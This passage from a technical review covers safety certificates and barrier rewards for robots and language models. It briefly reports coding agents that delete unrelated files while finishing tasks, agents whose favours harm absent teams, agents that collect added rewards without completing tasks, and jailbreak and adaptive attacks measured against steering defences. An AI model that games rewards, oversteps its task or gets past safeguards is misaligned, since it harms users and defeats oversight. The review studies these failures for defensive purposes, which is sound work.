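*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes these measures as limited to relatively simple environments, partly because they require the agent to observe the full state. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) addresses that requirement in theory by measuring how much an action changes the expected auxiliary values under the agent's beliefs about the state. It also weights impact so much more heavily than the task that even the largest possible gain in task reward cannot outweigh a relevant loss of options. This weight depends on a bound on the task reward, as the threshold p* for failure penalties does, and it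 grows without limit as the smallest loss to be prevented approaches zero. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adjusts the weight during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a different objection: the agent preserves its own options and not other people's. If a strong robot can lift the box out of the corner, it loses almost none of its options by pushing the box there, even if the person who needs the box can't move it. The paper constrains harm to the other party first and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that constraint.

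Software agents built on language models have made side effects a practical problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes its task but also does harm, such as deleting unrelated files. Reading can also remove an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents on files and records where reading something makes a later change impossible.

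Recent tests of such agents often define forbidden changes directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) specifies which objects and fields the agent may change in each of 201 tasks, and counts every other change as damage. This is more precise than a general measure of lost options, but someone has to decide which changes to allow for every task.

Penalties on these agents also have the familiar drawback of discouraging help. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one another that risked harming an absent team. A penalty for such harm reduced the share of risky favours that caused it from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback about the errors their changes caused helped agents keep granting favours and find safer ways to do them.

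## Invariant rewards on robots and with learned certificates

The ledge example has four states, so its viability kernel is easy to write down by hand. The Unitree G1, the humanoid robot from the section on barrier terms, can have 29 joints. Its state includes an angle and a speed for each joint, which makes 58 numbers, plus the position and tilt of its body. A certificate reward is useful on such a machine only if someone can find a suitable function h and training with h makes the robot safer.

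### Why a grid fails

The direct way to compute the kernel is to divide the states into cells, mark every cell in the failure set, and then keep marking cells from which every action leads to a marked cell. The cells left unmarked approximate the kernel. Massiani and colleagues used a grid of about 120,000 cells for a satellite whose state has two numbers. At 100 cells per number, a system with four numbers needs 100 million cells and one with six needs a trillion. The joints of the G1 take 58 numbers, so even two cells per number would give 2⁵⁸ cells, or about 3 × 10¹⁷.

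One way to avoid the grid is to fix the robot's motion in advance. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) covers motions learned from demonstrations, where the robot's position alone determines its velocity and every path ends at the same target. With no actions to choose, the safety value of a state is the smallest margin along the single path that starts there, which one simulated run can compute. The run can stop once the robot is close to the target, provided no obstacles are nearby. If the distance to the target shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t/2), with t in seconds, a robot that starts 1 metre away is within 1 centimetre after about 9.2 seconds.

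Vats and colleagues tested this certificate on a seven-joint arm. It certifies the largest region that the fixed motion keeps safe, which can be much smaller than the viability kernel. If the fixed motion is to walk to the ledge and jump, the certified region is empty, although the robot could stay safe in three places. Vats and colleagues also add a filter that corrects the motion when the predicted path hits an obstacle, but their proof of safety covers only states whose predicted path was already clear.

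### A barrier on part of the robot

Another way is to write a barrier function for a few important quantities, such as the position of a foot, and leave out the rest. Yang and colleagues do this in CBF-RL, which they published in October 2025. During training, a safety filter checks each velocity v that the policy proposes. The proposal passes if ∇h·v + αh ≥ 0, where ∇h·v is the rate at which h would change. This is the barrier condition in continuous time. If the proposal fails, the filter replaces it with v_safe, the nearest velocity that meets the condition. The policy also receives a weighted reward of

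min{0, ∇h·v + αh} + exp(−|v − v_safe|²/σ²) − 1.

The first part is the clipped residual from the section on barrier terms. The second part is 0 when the filter doesn't change the proposed action, and falls towards −1 as the correction grows. For example, let α = 1 and σ = 0.5, and suppose a robot 0.2 metres from an obstacle proposes to drive straight at it at 0.5 metres per second. The condition allows only 0.2 metres per second. The first part of the reward is then −0.3 and the second is about −0.3, so with a weight of 100 the proposal reduces the robot's reward by about 60.

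Yang and colleagues used that weight in a two-dimensional task in which an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The agent gets up to 20 points per step for moving closer to the goal and loses points for moving away. They trained agents with the barrier reward, the filter, both or neither, then tested each in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without the filter |
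| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward and filter | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Without the filter at test time, the reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is within sampling error for 1,000 environments. Also training with the filter seems to help more when the dynamics are noisy, where the success rates were 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the reward alone. But Yang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs. The agent trained with neither the filter nor the reward is also a weak baseline, because the separate penalty for a collision was only 1 point.

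The agent trained with the filter alone did worse than the agent trained with neither, and the ledge example suggests why. Suppose a filter turns every attempted jump into a step on the spot. Attempting to jump and choosing to stay are then both worth 10 points, so the robot may learn either. If it learns to attempt the jump, it will fall when someone removes the filter. Adding any positive penalty for the attempt makes staying the better choice, because the filter keeps the robot from ever collecting the 12 points for jumping. Without the filter, the penalty would have to be more than 2.

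Removing the filter at run time raises the failure rate of the agent trained with both from 1% to 7.3%, although Yang and colleagues describe their agents as safe without it. An engineer who can run the filter on the finished robot still has a good reason to.

They also prove that the continuous-time filter works in a simulator that moves in steps of length Δt. After k steps, h is at least

(1 − αΔt)ᵏh(q₀) − μ/(αΔt),

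where q₀ is the starting position and μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line over one step. The second term vanishes as Δt shrinks. The proof assumes that h is smooth, but in the two-dimensional task h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which has a kink wherever two of them are equally near. The filter also applies the condition only to the nearest one, so a correction can push the agent towards another.

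### Tests on a humanoid

For the G1, Yang and colleagues wrote one barrier function for walking and another for stairs. The walking barrier is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle. A depth camera locates the obstacle, and the software treats it as a cylinder. When an operator commanded it to walk into an obstacle, the robot changed its velocity and avoided the collision without a filter.

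On stairs, h is the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, the vertical face of a step. The robot climbed wooden steps 14 centimetres high and concrete steps outdoors. It also went up and down steps 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the barrier caught its feet and stumbled. That policy also lacked the new reward for lifting the feet and the penalty on foot forces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the barrier's effect. Yang and colleagues show individual runs but don't give a success rate for the hardware.

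The stair test does show one advantage of a reward over a filter. A filter would have to compute h during the climb, which is impossible here because the robot can't see the stairs. The reward needed the positions of the steps only in simulation, where the policy learned to climb by feel.

However, a barrier on the foot protects only the foot. A robot that falls over backwards never brings its foot closer to the riser, so it satisfies the condition throughout the fall. Even for the foot, the protection is approximate, because the barrier relies on a simplified model of the robot.

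### A barrier reward that failed

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, obtained a very different result. Their agent steers a wheeled robot that moves at a fixed speed of 0.2 metres per second in an arena 1.5 metres wide, with one obstacle and one goal in random positions. They compared four agents, with 10 training runs each:

- An agent trained with soft actor-critic on the task reward alone learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle reliably.
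- With a filter during training, the agent learned to reach the goal, but it drove through the obstacle when they removed the filter.
- With a barrier-based reward and no filter, it learned neither part of the task and moved about almost at random.
- With a filter that they gradually faded out, it learned both, and it also learned to drive out of the obstacle after a collision.

The printed formula for the barrier-based reward has the wrong sign. It is

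|v_cbf − v_des| + |a_cbf − a_rl| inside the safe distance, and 0 elsewhere,

where v_des is the fixed speed, a_rl is the agent's steering, and v_cbf and a_cbf are the speed and steering that the barrier filter would choose. This is never negative, so it would reward the agent for disagreeing with the filter. The text describes the term as a penalty, and the conclusion mentions its negative values, so the missing minus sign is probably a misprint. The paper has a similar slip in its formula for the fading filter, whose weight starts at 0 and then decreases, although it has to start at 1. If the training code had the same sign error as the printed reward, though, the failure would say nothing about barrier rewards.

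If the code was right, several differences from CBF-RL could explain the failure. Guerrier and colleagues give 10 points for reaching the goal and nothing for getting closer, so a barrier term can keep the agent away from the obstacle but can't guide it to the goal. A collision subtracts 10 points at every step and doesn't end the episode. The robot and the obstacle each have a radius of 0.2 metres, and the robot moves 2 centimetres per step, so an agent that drives across the middle of the obstacle takes about 40 steps and can lose 400 points. After doing this a few times, it may learn low values for the whole area before it finds the goal.

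The barrier term also takes effect late and is small. It applies only within 0.45 metres of the obstacle's centre, and a collision happens at 0.4 metres, so a robot driving straight ahead gets two or three steps of warning. CBF-RL's term can apply at any distance if the robot is approaching too fast. The steering part of Guerrier and colleagues' penalty is at most 1.4 points per step, and the agent can't reduce the other part by choosing a better speed, because it controls only the steering.

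Neither study varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. The agent without a barrier reward failed too, so the barrier reward probably didn't cause the failure. The agent almost never found the task reward, and a reward for avoiding obstacles couldn't make up for that.

### Balance under a heavy load

In October 2026, Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *HULK*, applied CBF-RL to a G1 that carries heavy objects. Their barrier function depends on the capture point, which is where the robot would have to support itself on the ground to come to a stop. In a simple model of the robot as a pendulum, the capture point is

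ξ = c + v/ω, with ω = √(g/z),

where c is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, v is its velocity, z is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of 0.7 metres, ω is about 3.7 per second, so a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second has a capture point 13 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass. This plays the same part as stopping distance did for the braking car, because it combines position and speed into one measure of whether the robot can still stop.

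If the capture point lies beyond the robot's feet, the robot can't stop without taking a step. In the model, the gap between the capture point and the point of support doubles about every 0.19 seconds. Dang and colleagues set h to 1 when the capture point is above the feet or a predicted next footprint, and h falls to 0 at a maximum permitted distance from them. They also shift the capture point to account for the force of the load.

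The table compares two simulated policies that differed in the barrier training. All errors are averages, and lower is better except in the last two rows.

| Measure | Without barrier | With barrier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward speed error, 10 kg on each arm (m/s) | 0.242 | 0.210 |
| Sideways speed error, 10 kg on each arm (m/s) | 0.257 | 0.142 |
| Arm error under the strongest wrist forces (radians) | 0.162 | 0.176 |
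| Combined speed and turning error under the same forces | 0.839 | 0.948 |
| Worst margin of the capture point after a push (m) | −0.251 | −0.162 |
| Largest push survived from every direction (N) | 110 | 130 |

The barrier improved balance but made the robot slightly worse at following commands under strong wrist forces. The margin was still negative in the average push, though less so, which means that the capture point still left the area of support around the two feet. Dang and colleagues trained one policy of each kind and repeated only the tests, so some of the difference may come from chance in training.

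In an appendix, they write that the training filter and the final policy "do not inherit the ideal invariance guarantee". The method departs from the proof's assumptions in several ways. The filter can change the policy's intended joint movement by at most 30%, so it only partly corrects a badly unsafe proposal. It also uses an approximate slope for h that ignores how joint movements change the robot's velocity. After training, the robot runs without any filter. The policy on the hardware is a student network that imitates two others, only one of which had the barrier training.

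That student was nevertheless the best overall of the four controllers they tested on a real G1. It succeeded in 5 of 6 attempts to push and pull a 150-kilogram cart, and in all 12 attempts to carry a payload, a small fridge or a canister. The best competing controllers succeeded in 3 of 6 attempts with the cart and 6 of 12 in the carrying tasks. On the real robot, they didn't test a student trained without the barrier, so these results support the whole system and not the barrier in particular.

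### Training a certificate as a neural network

Engineers who understood which quantities mattered designed all of these barriers. When nobody can write h by hand, a neural network can learn it. The usual method turns each condition in the definition of a barrier function into a penalty. Training then penalizes the network for every sampled failure state where h is not negative and for every sampled step that leaves the certified region.

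In 2021, Luo and Ma, in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, built some of the conditions into the formula itself:

h(s) = 1 − log(1 + exp(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s).

Here f is the neural network, s₀ is the starting state, and B is a function that is close to 0 in safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. Whatever the network has learned, h is about 1 − log 2, or 0.31, at the starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Training only has to ensure that the policy never leaves the region where h is non-negative. To do this, the algorithm searches the region for the state whose next state has the lowest h, and adjusts the network there.

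The agent learned its policy, its certificate and a model of the dynamics together, starting from a policy that was safe but earned little reward. It explored only inside the certified region, which grew as the model improved. In four simulated pole-balancing tasks, it had no safety violations, even during training, while the other methods typically had hundreds. On two of the tasks, ordinary soft actor-critic eventually earned more reward.

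This record isn't a proof, because the search can miss the worst state and the model's error estimates are only heuristic. The tasks' states also have only two to four dimensions. Luo and Ma say the main obstacle to larger problems is the amount of data needed to learn an accurate dynamics model.

### Violations between the samples

A certificate that satisfies its conditions at every sampled state may still violate them at states that were not sampled. If a run reaches one state where a condition fails, the certificate guarantees nothing about the rest of that run.

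A small share of bad states can still mean a large risk. If the condition failed in 0.1% of states and a run visited states at random, the run would have a 63% chance of reaching a bad state within 1,000 steps. Real runs don't visit states at random. A policy might never go near the bad states, or it might go to them often because a large task reward lies just beyond the edge of the true safe region.

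Checking a condition at sampled states can prove that it holds everywhere if the barrier residual can't change too quickly. If the residual changes by at most K per unit of distance and every state is within a distance d of a sample, then a residual of at least Kd at every sample is enough. But the number of samples needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The alternative is a formal verifier, a program that either proves a property for every possible input or finds a counterexample. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, used one on a simulated spacecraft that has to dock without breaking a speed limit. Its state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. Their certificate W works in the opposite direction from h, since low values are safe:

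1. W is at most 1 in every starting state;
2. from any state outside the goal where W is at most 1, the next step lowers W by at least a fixed amount or reaches the goal;
3. W is above 1 in every unsafe state.

A spacecraft that starts with W at most 1 can therefore never become unsafe. Because W is bounded below, it can't fall forever, so the spacecraft must also reach the goal.

Mandal and colleagues trained the controller and the certificate until neither broke a condition at any training point. The verifier then searched for violations elsewhere. If it found any, they added points near each violation to the training data and repeated the process. In their smallest listed problem, this took an average of 4.8 rounds. In every round except the last, the verifier found a violation even though there were none at the training points.

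To keep verification feasible, they used a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30. The G1 policy in CBF-RL is much larger, with layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons. With a 12-hour limit, they verified a single certificate for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis in only two of five attempts. For 4 metres, all five attempts ran out of time.

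They did much better by chaining certificates. The first controller brings the spacecraft to the goal from a small region. The second only has to bring it to the region the first certificate covers, and so on. With five certificates, they covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in as little as 5.7 hours.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reduces the computation each check needs. It bounds the network's slopes between two linear functions over a box of states, so one check covers every state in the box. This makes it possible to verify larger networks than earlier verifiers could handle. However, the bounds become loose over large boxes, and the number of small boxes needed still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

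### Certificates built from camera images

Some failures, such as spilling sweets from a bag, are easy to see but hard to define. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore computes safety from images. Its method first trains a world model, which compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent and predicts how the latent changes after each action. A second network learns from labelled images which latents show a failure. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates the worst-moment value from the section on safety-only rewards, using the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues.

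The latent in one experiment has 544 numbers, too many to compute an exact solution. The learned filter still reduced failures by 63.6% compared with a policy that imitates demonstrations. When people used a robot arm to move an open bag of sweets, the filter corrected movements that would have caused a spill. Training happens in the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill real sweets each time it tries an unsafe action.

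Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution would be safe only relative to the data behind the world model and the failure labels. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that both training and filtering rely on imagined futures, which can be wrong where the model has little data. Data is likely to be scarce near failures if the designers avoided them while collecting it. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses the same problem. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (November 2026) extended the approach to a walking robot, using a latent that combines camera images and body sensing.

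A latent can also leave out something that matters for safety. Suppose the ledge robot's camera can't distinguish the middle from the ledge, and the action "step forward" takes the robot from the middle to the ledge but makes it jump off if it's already there. Any filter that uses only the latent must treat the two positions the same. If it allows the step, the robot can jump off, and if it blocks the step, the robot can never reach the ledge. With the safe filter, a robot starting from the wall can get a return of at most 4.7 instead of 8.75, and a larger network or more training can't raise that limit.

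Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this loss by grouping recorded steps with similar latents and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and refuses every unsafe step in the data must also refuse at least that share of the safe steps. If the records in the camera example contain equal numbers of forward steps from the wall, the middle and the ledge, the overlap is 50%, because half of the safe steps share a cell with a jump.

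They also prove a bound on how often a filter lets unsafe actions through. The bound requires a score for how dangerous each action looks and a set of unsafe actions that the designer kept out of training. With 99 such actions and a permitted error of 5%, the filter refuses any action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of them. A new unsafe action then gets through with probability at most 5%, even if the score is poor, though a poor score typically makes the filter refuse more safe actions. In a visual navigation task, a separate network trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap of three designs, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions.

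This guarantee is much weaker than an invariant. It limits the chance of missing any one unsafe proposal, but if the errors are independent, a filter that misses 5% of unsafe proposals has a 64% chance of letting through at least one in 20. The guarantee also assumes that the robot meets the same kinds of unsafe action in use as in the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues explain that a barrier function on the latent can protect the real system if its margins are large enough to cover the world model's errors and the differences between states that share a latent. But computing those margins requires the true state, which a robot that relies on cameras doesn't have.

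### Certificates for tasks the agent has not seen

Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, use a learned certificate to test agents rather than train them. They consider families of similar tasks, such as driving a car past an obstacle from starting points that move further along with each task. Their certificate of correct generalization is a function of the state and the task number. It must be non-negative at safe states on the demonstrated paths, decrease along each successful path until the goal, decrease from one task to the next, and be negative at every unsafe state.

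They train a network to meet these conditions on the first four or five tasks, then run each agent on 6 or 15 new tasks and count the states where it breaks a condition. Agents with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks, and standard algorithms did badly on both measures. When there were obstacles, some agents had violation rates above 90%.

The theorem behind the certificate proves only that the demonstrated paths reach their goals safely, and a planner had already sorted those paths into successes and failures. On a new task, a violation means that the agent's path doesn't match the pattern of progress the network learned, so a safe but unusual route could count as one. The method also counts every step after a collision as a violation, which is partly why the count agrees with task success. The count may still help an engineer find where an agent started to go wrong, which a success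 rate can't do.

### The training signal scales further than the proof

Computing a barrier reward requires only the value and slope of h for the step the robot has just taken. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how many other states exist, which is why CBF-RL and HULK could use the reward on a humanoid. A proof has to cover every state the robot might reach, and the fully verified controller here has only four state variables and 40 neurons. There is also no theorem to use in place of such a proof, since Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty makes a neural policy safe.

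For a large robot, then, a certificate reward is best treated as a way to make failures rarer. An engineer who needs a guarantee has to keep a filter running on the finished robot, and the guarantee covers only the quantities the filter models.

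## Invariant rewards for language models

A robot engineer can usually define failure, such as hitting a wall, but may struggle to predict the motion that leads to it. The difficulty is reversed for a language model, whose individual steps are easy to describe but whose failures are hard to define.

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, describe text generation as a system that moves in discrete steps. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the old text with that token added. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the policy as the probability Pr(y|x) of an answer y to a prompt x. *DNAlign* (2026) instead builds the state from the network's internal activations, and some work on conversations treats each exchange as one step. If the model can use tools,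 the state must also include everything the tools can change, such as files, permissions, database records and sent messages.

A model that only writes text has few unviable states, because it can nearly always end its answer or change direction. Tools create more of them. For example, if an agent schedules a job to empty a customer table at midnight and then loses access to the scheduler, it can no longer save the table, even though the table is still intact.

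Several assumptions behind the earlier theorems no longer hold:

- **A known failure set.** Nobody has a formula for harmful text, so designers train a classifier and treat whatever it flags as the failure set.
- **Definite results.** The model picks tokens at random, and users and tools respond in ways it can't fully predict.
- **A visible state.** An agent sees what its tools print, which may be a small part of what they changed.
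- **Policies with no risk.** A language model's last step, the softmax, gives every token a probability above zero. A finite penalty in training can make a harmful sentence very unlikely but not impossible.

### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a term that keeps the trained policy π close to a reference model π_ref, often the same model before this training. The objective is

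the expected value of r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is a weight. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

The best policy for this objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substitute this into the objective. The result is β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second part is highest, at zero, when π equals π*.

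Suppose the reference model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 1, the trained model gives the second answer with probability 0.1e/(0.9 + 0.1e), or 0.23. At β = 0.1, the probability is 0.9996.

The penalty therefore prevents training from raising any answer's probability by more than a factor of exp((r_max − r_min)/β), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, an answer that the reference model gives once in a million times could become as common as 1 in 45.

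This limit applies equally to good and bad answers, so it does not guarantee that the trained model has any particular property. If two answers have the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged for every β. For example, if the reference model gives a harmful answer a tenth as often as a harmless one, the trained model will too, unless the two answers have different rewards.

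The KL penalty can also weaken the effect of a failure penalty. Suppose the ledge robot chooses once between staying forever, worth 10, and jumping, worth 12, and that the reference robot jumps with probability 0.1. At β = 1, the trained robot jumps with probability 0.45. A failure penalty of 3 was enough to stop the jump in the original problem, but here the robot still jumps with probability 0.039. Reducing this to one in a million requires a penalty of about 13.6.

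If the reference robot never jumps, however, the formula multiplies by zero, so the trained robot never jumps either, for any β above zero. The KL penalty keeps the probability of an action at zero wherever the reference policy sets it to zero. A softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so an ordinary reference model has no such zeros to preserve.

### Limits on average cost

Another approach is to score harm separately from helpfulness. In 2023 Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF, which *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) describes as safe fine-tuning by Lagrangian optimisation. One learned model gives each answer a reward for helpfulness, and another gives it a cost for harm. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. To do this, the algorithm trains the language model on the reward minus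 λ times the cost. The multiplier λ acts as a failure penalty, which the algorithm raises when the average cost is above the limit and lowers when it is below.

A limit on average cost is not an invariant, because harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If harmless answers have a cost of −1 and the limit is 0, a model can give 99 harmless answers and one with a cost of 50 and still meet the limit, since its average is −0.49. If harmless answers have a cost of 0 and harmful ones a cost of 1, a limit of 0.01 allows one harmful answer in every hundred. A model at that limit is almost certain to give a harmful answer within a thousand answers.

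A limit of exactly zero would be stricter, like the zero-risk requirement discussed earlier. If no cost can be negative, the average is zero only when every answer the model could give has zero cost. A model that gives every token some probability could give any answer, so it can't meet that limit if any harmful answer exists.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* applies the constraint during generation instead of training. It aims for answers that are safe "almost surely", meaning with probability approaching one. Its method tracks the safety budget in the state, as Sauté Markov decision processes do, so the decoder can reject a continuation when an answer has used up its own budget, regardless of the average over other answers. This is much closer to an invariant, although it still applies to safety scores assigned by a learned model.

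### Barrier functions on text

Most existing barrier functions for language models work as filters rather than rewards. *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, an October 2026 survey, calls such methods test-time alignment because an external controller regulates the network without changing its weights.

The idea goes back at least to August 2024, when Miyaoka and Inoue proposed a barrier filter for tokens in *CBF-LLM*. Their 2025 paper develops it with a classifier that scores the sentiment of a text. Their h is the "positive" score minus the larger of the "negative" and "neutral" scores. The filter allows a token only if the new text x' satisfies h(x') ≥ (1 − α)h(x), the barrier condition from the first section. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens.

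Miyaoka and Inoue prove that the filter makes the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that meets the condition. The formula for the KL penalty gives the same answer if forbidden tokens have a reward of minus infinity and allowed tokens have a reward of 0. The filter can apply that infinite penalty exactly, but training can only approximate it.

They tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, with 50 openings from Reddit posts. They chose openings that the classifier scored as positive but for which it did not score the unfiltered model's continuation as positive. A second language model then rated the finished texts from 0 to 1.

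| Rate α | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 |
| 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 |
| 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| 0 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 |

The filter keeps h non-negative throughout every text, provided that it can always find an allowed token. But the judge rated most of the filtered texts only slightly more positive than the unfiltered ones. At α = 0, where h may never fall, one text ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa", which satisfied the classifier but did little to make the reply cheerful. Also, the classifier's scores are less reliable for unfinished sentences because it was trained on complete texts.

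Checking every token can also reject harmless text. "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" is a compliment overall, but its opening is negative. Miyaoka and Inoue address this by checking blocks of several tokens at a time. With three-token blocks and two candidates to choose from, none of the filtered texts ended as non-positive, compared with 30% for a method that picks the better of two candidates without a constraint. Used as a reward, the clipped residual would have the same problem with this compliment as with the walk to the ledge, because a large enough weight would teach the model not to begin the sentence.

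A conversation can also have unviable states, because an answer that is harmless by itself may leave the model in a position where the next message will draw out a harmful one. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) therefore defines safety over all reasonable next messages. A conversation is invariantly safe if, once its answers are in a certain set of safe answers, no reasonable message can take the next answer outside that set. The paper's barrier function is the worst predicted danger over those messages, and a filter blocks a message if the prediction for it is unsafe.

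Hu and colleagues prove that the conversation is invariantly safe if this worst case stays on the safe side both now and after the next message. But the proof applies to a learned model of conversations, with danger labels from another language model. It also requires the set of reasonable messages, which nobody can list. To train the barrier, they assume that the attacks in their data are the worst possible messages at each point.

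### Barrier functions inside the network

Other methods change the numbers inside the network before it chooses a token. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) put one extra token in front of the prompt and let a controller change it as the text passes through the network's layers, treating depth in the network as time. They prove that controlling this token is enough to make a toxicity classifier a barrier function for almost every choice of the attention weights, which determine how tokens influence one another. The proof requires that the classifier is smooth and that there is always a direction in which its score changes. They do not design the controller.

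The last assumption can't hold everywhere. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) models each token as a point on a closed surface, and any smooth score on such a surface has a highest and a lowest point, where its slope is zero. The paper therefore claims a guarantee only while the system stays away from these points. It also requires the safety score to stay above a positive margin, using a function that grows without limit as the score falls towards that margin. The score then never drops below its starting value or a chosen target, whichever is lower.

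Singh and colleagues compared this controller with an ordinary barrier filter on a toy network with two tokens, in 150 trials. The median closest approach to the unsafe region was 0.34 with the new controller and 0.08 with the ordinary filter. Neither controller let the score become unsafe, but with the new one the score fell below its margin in 1.3% of trials, which should be impossible under the theorem. This is probably because the theorem assumes continuous control and the simulation moved in steps. They state that their guarantees apply to the mathematical model and the classifier's score, not to a deployed language model.

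In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a less formal version on real models. They trained small networks to give non-negative values to hidden states (the activations at one layer) from safe answers and negative values to those from unsafe answers. While the model writes, their method checks the hidden state's value and, if it is too low, shifts the state just enough to meet the barrier condition.

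The table compares each original model with its steered version. The first pair of columns gives the average success rate of nine kinds of attack. The training data came from the same kinds of attack but used different harmful requests. The second pair gives the success rate of an attack that adapts to the defended model, and the third gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Known attacks, before | After | Adaptive attack, before | After | Harmless prompts refused, before | After |
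| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% | 28.0% | 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% | 20.4% | 21.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% | 41.6% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% | 27.6% | 29.4% |

These improvements are large for a method that adds 2.4 milliseconds to each corrected token. The results against the adaptive attack are much less consistent, and for Gemma they varied widely between training runs. Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell from 25% to 13%, a drop that the overall description of preserved usefulness leaves out.

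Stronger steering made Qwen safer but less useful. At 100 times the default strength, the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.7% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless prompts.

Tran and colleagues prove that their correction keeps the hidden state in the safe region locally, in a one-step model where they can move the hidden state freely. The proof does not extend to a whole answer, because the network computes a new hidden state for the next token. They also state that the guarantee depends on the learned barrier capturing the intended property. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies reachability analysis to hidden states to try to predict beyond one step and detect an unsafe answer before the model has written it.

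### Potentials from model feedback

Language models can also supply rewards for other agents, for example by judging how close a robot is to finishing its task. These judgements are often wrong, so potential-based shaping is an attractive way to use them. Mistakes in the potential can slow learning, but by the shaping theorem they can't change which policies are best.

A badly designed reward that lacks the potential-based form can make an agent worse at its task. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write reward code for agents in small grid worlds. A common fault was "reward flooding", where an agent can collect the added rewards without completing the task. In a world with lava, the model's first attempt lowered the success rate from 64% to 38%, although results varied a lot between runs. Feedback about such faults often helped.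 In one task with a locked door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time with no added reward and 97.6% after the model had revised its code. Much of that gain may come from describing the common faults in the prompt rather than from the repair process.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) use the safer form in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. A small vision language model compares pairs of images and picks the one nearer the goal. A network turns these preferences into a potential between 0 and 0.9, which is set to zero in terminal states. Earlier work used such preferences directly as the reward, so it needed accurate labels. By using a potential instead, Müller and Kudenko could speed up learning in simulated robot tasks with a cheaper, less accurate model.

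Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, claim the same protection for an agent whose language model sets a series of subgoals and scores progress towards each. They tested this on a three-state problem, where the best policy stayed the same even when the potential was 20 times the size of the task reward. But their construction has two gaps.

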